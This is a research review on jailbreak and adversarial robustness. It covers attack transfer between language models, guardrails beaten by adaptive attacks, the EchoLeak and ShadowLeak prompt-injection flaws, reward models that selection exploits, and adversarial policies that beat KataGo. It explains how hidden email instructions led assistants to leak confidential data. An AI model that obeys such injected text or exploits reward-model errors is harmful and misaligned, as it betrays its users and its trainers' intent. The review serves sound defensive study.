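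Mistral-7B did worst against every attack family, as expected under the proxy claim. Among the other six models, failure rates ranged from 56% to 64% under obfuscation and from 18% to 82% under hypothetical framing. A model's resistance to one therefore gave almost no indication of its resistance to the other. Llama-3-8B was the most robust to hypothetical framing but did slightly worse than average under obfuscation.

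However, the result depends heavily on what counts as a successful attack. Only 7.1% of the answers to obfuscated requests contained clearly usable harmful content. The rest of the 62.3% average came from partial answers. Llama-3.1-8B's overall failure rate was 18.4%, the second lowest, if partial answers count, and 0.4%, the lowest, if only clearly harmful ones do. A simpler test that looks for stock refusal phrases gave it the highest rate, 40.8%. That test matched straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of the model's refusals as successful attacks. Correcting those alone would lower the model's rate to about 21%.

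Niloy and Rahaman call their results provisional because nobody has validated the main judge against human labels, and a preliminary check found much less harm. The judge, Phi-4-14B, was also one of the models being tested. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of how fragile such rankings are than of which model is safest.

Model size didn't explain the differences, though seven models are too few to rule out a link. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a larger study of attacks on text classification, also found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training.

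### Similarity within model families

Models from one developer often share training data, safety methods and design, so they might also share weaknesses. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 models, most from 2023 and 2024, through conversations of up to four turns. Each conversation followed one of five patterns, such as telling a personal story or asking for help with a problem. The researchers compared the models' attack success rates across the patterns and ten categories of harm. These rates correlated at around 0.9 between most pairs of GPT models and at over 0.9 between the Gemini models. Two Llama 2 models of different sizes also resembled each other, but Llama 3 was more vulnerable than either.

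A correlation of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing the correlation between models from different developers. Some categories of harm may be easier to get past almost any model, as Chang and colleagues found for templates and requests.

Nihal and colleagues also conclude that each model is most vulnerable to a particular attack pattern. Their evidence is mixed, because the most effective pattern sometimes changed with the requests. On 50 especially toxic requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash was most vulnerable to personal stories, and technical questions were among the least effective patterns. On the full set of 300 requests, technical questions worked best against it. The most effective pattern also differed between the two tests for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's chat model. A model's vulnerability may therefore depend on the combination of pattern and subject, or some of the differences may be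 due to chance.

Different patterns succeeded on different requests. The best single pattern worked on Claude 3 Haiku for 36.7% of the requests, but at least one of the five worked for 75%. This suggests that resisting one pattern gives limited protection against the rest. But trying the best pattern five times might also have raised its success rate, since the attacks involve some randomness.

### Predicting which models are susceptible

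If a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks follows its general behaviour, a few answers should be enough to estimate it. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this on 79 models in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They converted each model's answers to a small set of prompts into lists of numbers that represent the answers' meaning, and treated models as neighbours if they gave similar answers to the same prompts. They then used the failure rates of a new model's neighbours to predict how often it would fail on the full set of 2,622 prompts.

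Combining this prediction with the new model's own failures on just five prompts was more accurate than assuming the model was as susceptible as others from its provider. With 50 prompts, the combination was also very good at picking out the most susceptible quarter of models, scoring 0.94 on a scale where perfect detection scores 1 and guessing would score about 0.25.

Most of the success with 50 prompts came from simply counting how often the new model failed on them. That count had 84% of the weight in the combined prediction, compared with 17% when there was only one prompt. Similarity to other models helps mainly when a tester can run only a few prompts.

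More surprisingly, harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign that the method picks up a model's general behaviour. The result supports a version of the proxy claim, since a model's answers to harmless prompts help predict how susceptible it is to attack. But it doesn't show that the behaviour causes the susceptibility, because models with similar answers may have had similar training. The method also predicts only an overall rate, not which prompts will work.

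### Why some jailbreaks transfer and others do not

Two models can fail equally often but be vulnerable to different attacks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which gives 380 pairs if each model serves as both the source and the target of a transferred attack. They tested 33 types of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to each combination. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average score of those answers for helpful and harmful content.

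They measured similarity inside the models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in one of its later layers. If G₁ and G₂ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

A value of 1 means that both models group the prompts in exactly the same way.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

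Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In one case this raised the models' similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the imitated model, even though the training included none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests. The same happened with two other pairs of models. This is good evidence that ordinary behaviour and vulnerability are connected, but the training may have changed more than the measured similarity. Angell and colleagues also warn that weak judges make transfer look more common than it is, because they count a jailbreak as successful when the model doesn't refuse but says nothing harmful.

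Not all attacks change the prompt. Someone with full access to a model can instead alter its internal representation, the list of numbers that the model computes from the input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why input attacks can transfer when these internal attacks usually don't. Their argument starts with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and then calculates a weighted sum:

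$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network computes exactly the same function but stores its representation in rotated coordinates. It uses Q⁻¹φ(x) in place of φ(x) and Qᵀw in place of w, where Q is a rotation, so the two changes cancel. Any altered input must then affect both networks in the same way. Adding a change δ to the representation, however, has different effects:

$$\text{first network: } w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second network: } w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

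Suppose that the representation has two numbers and w = (1, 0). The most effective small change is δ = (0.1, 0), which raises the first network's output by 0.1. If Q turns everything by 90 degrees, δ becomes (0, 0.1) and the second network's output doesn't change at all. With H dimensions and a random rotation, the average size of the effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

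$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For H = 4,096 this is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but experiments gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different seeds. Attacks on the images transferred between the classifiers, while attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer, apart from some success at the first layer. Internal attacks on language models also rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. The representations of those versions were still nearly aligned, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independent models.

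This may also explain why two earlier studies could not get image jailbreaks to transfer between models that accept both pictures and text. Many such models pass a picture through an adapter that converts it into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that, because each model learns its own adapter, changing the picture is more like changing the representation than changing the text. In their tests, text jailbreaks built on two such models worked on 14 others from 0% to 100% of the time. Attacks on the picture's representation after the adapter could also transfer, which supports their explanation.

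Angell and colleagues' results fit this account because their measure of similarity ignores rotations. Two models can group prompts in the same way, and so be vulnerable to the same text, while storing the prompts in different coordinates. If an internal attack doesn't transfer between two models, that is therefore no evidence that they have different weaknesses. In the mathematical example, the attack doesn't transfer even though the networks give the same answer to every possible input.

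### Defences against unseen attacks

Robustness transfer is the extent to which a defence built against some jailbreaks also stops others on the same model. Many developers use guardrails, separate models that screen prompts or answers for harmful content. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested the guardrail LlamaGuard on 1,879 unsafe prompts and on versions disguised by ten types of jailbreak. LlamaGuard blocked 81.6% of the originals and 57.5% of the disguised versions. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also reports that a version of LlamaGuard performed substantially worse on three types of jailbreak absent from its training.

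Public tests can hide a guardrail's weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of new prompts that did not come from public datasets. The guardrail may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. The new prompts may also have been harder.

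Training the model itself to resist attacks has a similar limitation. Nihal and colleagues fine-tuned three models to resist one conversation pattern at a time. Attack success fell by 15 to 32 percentage points more for the pattern used in training than for others. A defence that checks for attacks while the model is in use was less specialised to particular patterns.

A defence can also work on one model and fail on another. Niloy and Rahaman had models paraphrase each prompt before answering, which reduced successful attacks from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but not on Mistral-7B. Those figures come from only 20 prompts per model and rely on the faulty refusal test. Helm and colleagues found that defences chosen for one model worked better on models that behaved similarly, and that choosing a defence by a model's behaviour gave results 4.1% better than choosing by its provider.

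All these tests use attacks that existed before the defence, but a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran such adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been near zero. The team attacked each defence with whichever method seemed most promising, choosing from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human testers. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

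Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that add instructions or markings to the prompt had allowed as few as 1% of standard attacks, but attacks found by search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. One model trained against known attacks had withstood 98% of standard attacks but failed against 96% of adaptive ones, and another failed every time. Of four filters that screen for prompt injection, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. A defence that relies on a hidden check failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked.

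These percentages aren't comparable across defences, because the tests and models differed. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, to test whether anyone could break a defence at all. A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still stop casual ones. But the results do show that resisting a fixed list of jailbreaks is very weak evidence of resisting new ones. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defences that add instructions to the prompt, so those instructions apparently left the underlying weaknesses in place.

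A language model that withstands a strong automated attack may still have weaknesses that people can find. On a selected group of defences and tasks, an automated search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. For images, by contrast, simple gradient attacks had long been far better than people at finding errors.

Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image models, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed but adversarial training worked against the types of attack it included. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for language models because good attacks take much longer to find. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did from adversarial training at every model size it covered. However, the trend suggests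 that larger models could eventually give defenders the advantage.

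## From a weakness found in testing to a real attack

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and a reason to keep going. Real attackers have to find both for themselves. The signal claim, that a weakness found in testing shows how real attackers could strike, therefore depends on more than the weakness. Five other things have to be true:

1. The attacker can get a harmful input to the model.
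2. The attacker knows enough about the model to build the attack, or can build it on another model and rely on attack transfer.
3. No cheaper method would achieve the same thing.
4. The attacker gains something when the model fails.
5. The rest of the system doesn't stop the attack.

### A road sign and an email

Papers on adversarial examples often describe a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that anyone who wanted to cause a crash would do this. A subtle pattern takes expertise to design and may not work on the car's own model. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to make the car safe at junctions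 where the sign is missing.

It is also hard to make a subtle pattern that still works when photographed. In a set of slides, the security practitioner Mathis Hammel shows an altered picture of a stop sign that a classifier labels "speed limit 50" with 99.9% confidence. The classifier labels a smartphone photo of the same picture "stop" with 97.6% confidence. Larger stickers can still work when photographed, but people can see them.

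Hiding instructions in an email is a more practical attack. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in it, which became known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it would retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and leak confidential information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

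| Condition | Altered road sign | Instructions in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the model | Anyone can walk up to a sign, but the pattern has to work at changing distances and angles | Anyone can send an email |
| Knowledge | The attacker needs the car's model or a similar one | The attacker writes in ordinary language and could practise on a purchased copy of the product |
| Cheaper methods | Removing or covering the sign | Tricking an employee, which depends on the employee making a mistake |
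| Gain | Little or no money | Confidential files |
| Rest of the system | The car has to cope with missing signs anyway | Three protections failed |

The road sign falls short on most of these conditions, while the email met all five until Microsoft fixed the flaw. An attacker might prefer the email to ordinary hacking. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that attacking a model through its normal inputs is much safer for the attacker than breaking into the computer it runs on, and could be easier at scale.

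### What attackers need to preserve

The stop sign is one example in a broader complaint. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly, usually as measured by an ℓp norm. They knew of no work that had used these rules to secure a real system. They asked what real attackers would have to preserve, and distinguished five cases:

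| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None that they found convincing |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A banned person whose disguise has to fool both face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still runs |
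| Any input at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate can use obvious cropping or a large border because viewers will put up with it, a spammer can write each message from scratch, and the EchoLeak attacker could write anything that passed for ordinary business. A limit on pixel changes doesn't describe the constraints on any of them.

The taxonomy also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The owner of a spam filter can retrain it on this week's spam, whereas research on defences usually assumes that the defender moves first and the attacker then studies the finished model.

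Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this attack easier. An attacker submitting random test images to Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 would need about 20 tries on average to find an error if the model had ordinary training, but about six if it had adversarial training at 8/255.

To show how little the usual rules cover, they attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit. They changed only the background of each image, by as much as they liked. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. Drawing random lines across the image also worked, and it required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts.

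Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this. He thought that for security the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. The fast gradient sign method tries almost none of the possible changes to an image, yet it reliably finds errors in most undefended networks. Goodfellow thought a defence that removes such predictable errors could be worth some loss of accuracy on unaltered images, depending on how often attacks occur.

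### What attackers do in practice

If small optimised changes rarely suit an attacker's needs, they should be rare in records of real attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades.

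These samples can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, because they include only pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attacker had optimised a page well enough for the detector to classify it as harmless with high confidence, the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can yet prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of evidence in its own field, network intrusion detection. Attackers there can't see the model's gradients, and outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it.

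An attacker also has to get past more than the model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning helps mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines results from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which change affected the result.

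Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money.

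Attackers who never compute gradients may still find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. This is plausible, but may be harder in practice than in published experiments. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, papers report success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks work less well on real cloud services.

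### Protections outside the model

Even a company that expects attacks may have better options than a robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper, argue that this is true of most companies. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one that is less accurate on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust one fails under attack only as often as it does on normal inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

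$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents by stopping attacks, and the right side is the harm its extra errors cause. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation simplifies to z = pA. If the non-robust model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

Few robust image classifiers come close to that. Hou and Liu's network lost 11 points of accuracy when they trained it at 8/255. If 1% of inputs were attacks, that loss would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about 13 times as much harm as an ordinary error. This estimate assumes that the network stops most attacks, but it kept only 31.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, which raises the figure to about 35 times.

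Such a ratio is realistic in some businesses. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bad loan. A bank may recover money from an ordinary borrower but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad, so lending to the fraudster could cost far more. The share of attacks matters just as much. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation for adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers soon broke. Even if it had worked as well as its designers reported, it would have been worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

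Raff and colleagues suggest several cheaper protections:

- Requiring a credit card or other identification makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.
- Hand-written rules can catch some cases that the model misses.
- Regular retraining can make an attack stop working before it has paid off.
- Checking a random sample of the model's decisions helps a company estimate how many attacks it faces.

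In one experiment, attackers with only partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Keeping a model's details secret therefore helps, although it doesn't make the model safe.

These protections work less well when attackers can get their own copy of the product. Researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus program Cylance and found that it classified malware as harmless if they added certain text from its list of trusted files. This resembles the old trick of adding innocent words to spam. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case. They also recommend robust models for the riskiest uses in governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

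The case against robust models elsewhere depends partly on Raff and colleagues' own judgement of how likely each kind of attack is. The likelihood can also change. They warn that if a company keeps improving its other security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### Weaknesses that reached products

Researchers have sometimes demonstrated a weakness before it appeared in widely used products. Reddy and Gujral credit Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024 that let instructions in an email make the assistant collect private data and put it in a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, but six months later Aim Security had an attack that needed no click.

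Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately to Microsoft, which fixed it in May 2025, before either company made it public. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), dates from 11 June. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack but listed exploitation as "none". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

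*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, not evidence of malicious use. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" a prompt injection to extract data from an AI product, but that wording is too strong, since they also say there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim. Still, a lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. ShadowLeak sent data out from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

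Microsoft recorded another "AI command injection" flaw in Copilot after it fixed EchoLeak, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) reproduces that record. This one required some action by the user, and Microsoft marked it as not exploited.

These cases support the signal claim for prompt injection, because researchers found a general weakness in how language models treat text that later affected products from two companies. They don't refute Gilmer and colleagues' argument, since none of the attacks involved a small change to a given input.

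The Copilot flaws complicate the advice to rely on protections outside the model. Copilot had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from its answers and a browser rule to block content from unapproved sites, but EchoLeak got past all three. An earlier version of the paper by Raff and colleagues appeared in June 2023, before any of these flaws, and their case studies don't include an assistant that reads outsiders' messages and can also open private files. Still, the reported fixes for EchoLeak also worked outside the model, for example by removing certain links and images from incoming content. Such protections can fail, but a company may be able to repair them much faster than train a new model.

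### What the public records count

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's development or use when they happen. MITRE ATLAS, a database run by the non-profit organisation MITRE, lists techniques for attacking AI systems and collects case studies. A taxonomy entry may describe an attack that has happened only in a laboratory, while a case study usually shows that an attack worked at least once. Neither source can show how common an attack is, because neither includes counts of failed attempts or systems at risk, and victims may not notice or disclose an attack.

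Many of the best-known cases aren't crimes. Raff and colleagues examined eight, mostly from ATLAS. Three were academic experiments, such as a patterned sticker on a hat that confuses face recognition. Three were security lapses or flaws that outsiders reported to the company, including the one in Cylance. In another, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results.

In the only clear case of criminal fraud, criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Making a convincing fake of someone's face is quite different from finding a small change that confuses a classifier, so even this case provides little evidence about adversarial examples in the usual sense. The eight cases are also not a representative sample, because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that didn't use machine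 learning and added some well-known research papers.

Official vulnerability records have a similar limitation, because each one describes a flaw rather than an attack. A severity score of 9.3 indicates how much damage a flaw could do, not how often anyone has exploited it. The number of records also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Microsoft, for example, published *CVE-2026-42824* about a Copilot flaw it had already fixed, and gave transparency as its only reason. If such records become more common, companies may have more flaws or may just be reporting more of them.

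Logs from deployed systems are better evidence of how often attackers use these methods. The phishing company could count the samples its detector was uncertain about in one month, and experts could check what the attackers had done. This count misses any attack that fooled the detector completely, but it measures what attackers sent to a real product.

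## How one vulnerable model affects the system around it

Many AI systems contain several models, and one model's mistake can become another's input or even its goal. If a spam filter wrongly passes a message, a second filter may still catch it. But if developers train another model to write messages that the filter passes, that model will learn to produce the messages the filter gets wrong. A weakness in one model does the most damage when a human attacker or a training process searches for it and nothing else checks the result.

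### Training that finds a model's errors

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the nonprofit FAR AI, argues that a vulnerable model can undermine methods for getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Most of these methods use a helper model to train or check a main model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a helper called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The main model then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including any bad answers that the reward model overrates.

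Training the main model to score well with a reward model puts it in an attacker's position, even if it isn't trying to fool anyone. Ordinary training toward a higher score can be enough to find the reward model's errors.

The risk depends on how developers use the helper. The essay rates it as high when the main model trains on the helper's scores. It rates the risk as low to medium when the main model learns to imitate people, since it then gains little from the helper's errors, and when a tool only inspects a finished model. But if developers keep adjusting a model until the tool finds nothing wrong, they may end up selecting a model that the tool misjudges.

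These ratings and forecasts are the essay's own judgement. It gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

### A reward model that errs once in 1,000 answers

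A simple calculation shows how selection can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a language model writes n answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. The example makes four assumptions:

- The answers are independent, and the reward model overrates each with a probability of 1 in 1,000.
- An overrated answer scores higher than any correctly scored one.
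- The real quality of the correctly scored answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly.
- Overrated answers are worthless, with a quality of 0.

An overrated answer wins whenever there is at least one among the n. The best of n correctly scored answers has an average quality of n/(n+1), so

$$P(\text{error wins}) = 1 - 0.999^n, \qquad \text{average quality} = 0.999^n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

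The last column of the table changes the second assumption so that an overrated answer scores higher than 99% of the correctly scored answers but lower than the best 1%. An overrated answer then wins only if at least one is present and none of the best 1% are, which has a probability of 0.99001ⁿ − 0.98901ⁿ.

| Number of answers, n | Error wins, if it outranks everything | Average quality of the winner in that case | Error wins, if it ranks below the best 1% |
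|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 | 0.003% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.01 | practically 0% |

If the reward model ranks errors above all other answers, an error wins half the time once n reaches 693. Real quality peaks at n = 31 and then falls, although the winning score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, where raising a score worsens what it is meant to measure. If errors rank below the best 1% of answers, increasing n eventually stops them from winning, because a large enough set nearly always contains a better answer. How far the reward model overrates bad answers can therefore matter more than how often it does so.

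Training can make the problem worse than in this example, because the language model can learn to write overrated answers more often than once in 1,000.

A second reward model may prevent the first one's errors from deciding which answer is chosen. Suppose it also errs once in 1,000 answers and the system uses the lower of the two scores. If the errors are independent, both models overrate the same answer once in a million, and a system choosing from 1,000 answers picks an overrated one only about 0.1% of the time. If a tenth of one model's errors are shared by the other, that rises to 9.5%. Independence is hard to achieve, as the work on attack transfer shows. The small language models studied by Chang and colleagues largely shared their strongest jailbreaks even when their training data differed.

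### Reward models and changes in wording

Real reward models make errors far more often than once in 1,000. *reWordBench* (2025) tests whether a reward model still scores the better of two answers higher after changes that should not affect their ranking. It applies 28 kinds of change to an existing benchmark. Reward models became substantially less accurate across many types of change, including natural ones such as paraphrasing. Under the more adversarial changes, their accuracy often fell below chance.

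Accuracy on the original benchmark was a poor guide to robustness. In a group of seven reward models that work as classifiers, the most accurate model on the original answers was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. However, training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases also made it more robust to other changes. This robustness transfer supports the idea that at least some of these errors have a common cause.

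Some of the fall in accuracy may be legitimate. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the same test, notes that the natural changes may not perfectly preserve meaning. One converts the text to speech and back, which could easily garble a technical answer. But both papers use a fixed list of changes, whereas a language model in training can try any wording, so it may find much larger errors.

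### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a good test of whether such weaknesses disappear as models become more capable, because programs play it far better than people and every game already has an opponent trying to win.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses those suggestions and estimates to explore possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

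Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. These adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could use its network to evaluate any position but had no access to its parameters.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, although its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The rest of the system could compensate for this weakness in the network. When KataGo searched with just eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. A hand-written rule against premature passing stopped it completely, and it lost all 1,000 test games.

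Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against KataGo with this rule, and it found a much deeper weakness. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

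Search probably helped so little because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a typical lost game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. But an early pass ends the game almost at once, so a short search can find the mistake.

KataGo's average strength did not reveal the weakness because its usual opponents didn't look for it. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so neither is likely to exploit a misjudgement they share. Many enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo since 2019, apparently without exploiting the flaw. The adversary is so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it.

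These results count against a broad version of the proxy claim, because KataGo is not generally fragile at Go even though a weak player can exploit one of its weaknesses. They support the signal claim much more strongly. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. Other people then used the attack against several other leading programs. The adversary itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

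### Three defences in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. FAR AI's summary of the work, *Beyond the Board*, adds one of the figures below, a 27% win rate against the December 2023 network. Each row gives the win rate of an adversary trained against that defence:

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
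|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary never beat the defended program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 92% of games. The extra training used 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. The May 2024 network faced a newer adversary than the December network did, so the higher win rate against the May network at 65,536 visits doesn't show that the defence got worse.

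Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, the final network could beat all the earlier adversaries but not reliably the latest one. The researchers also trained a new adversary, separate from those rounds, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. It won 81% of games when the defended network searched with 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so more search compensated for much of the remaining weakness.

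The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their program reached roughly the level of top human players, but cyclic attacks still beat it. They now think self-play is the most likely remaining cause.

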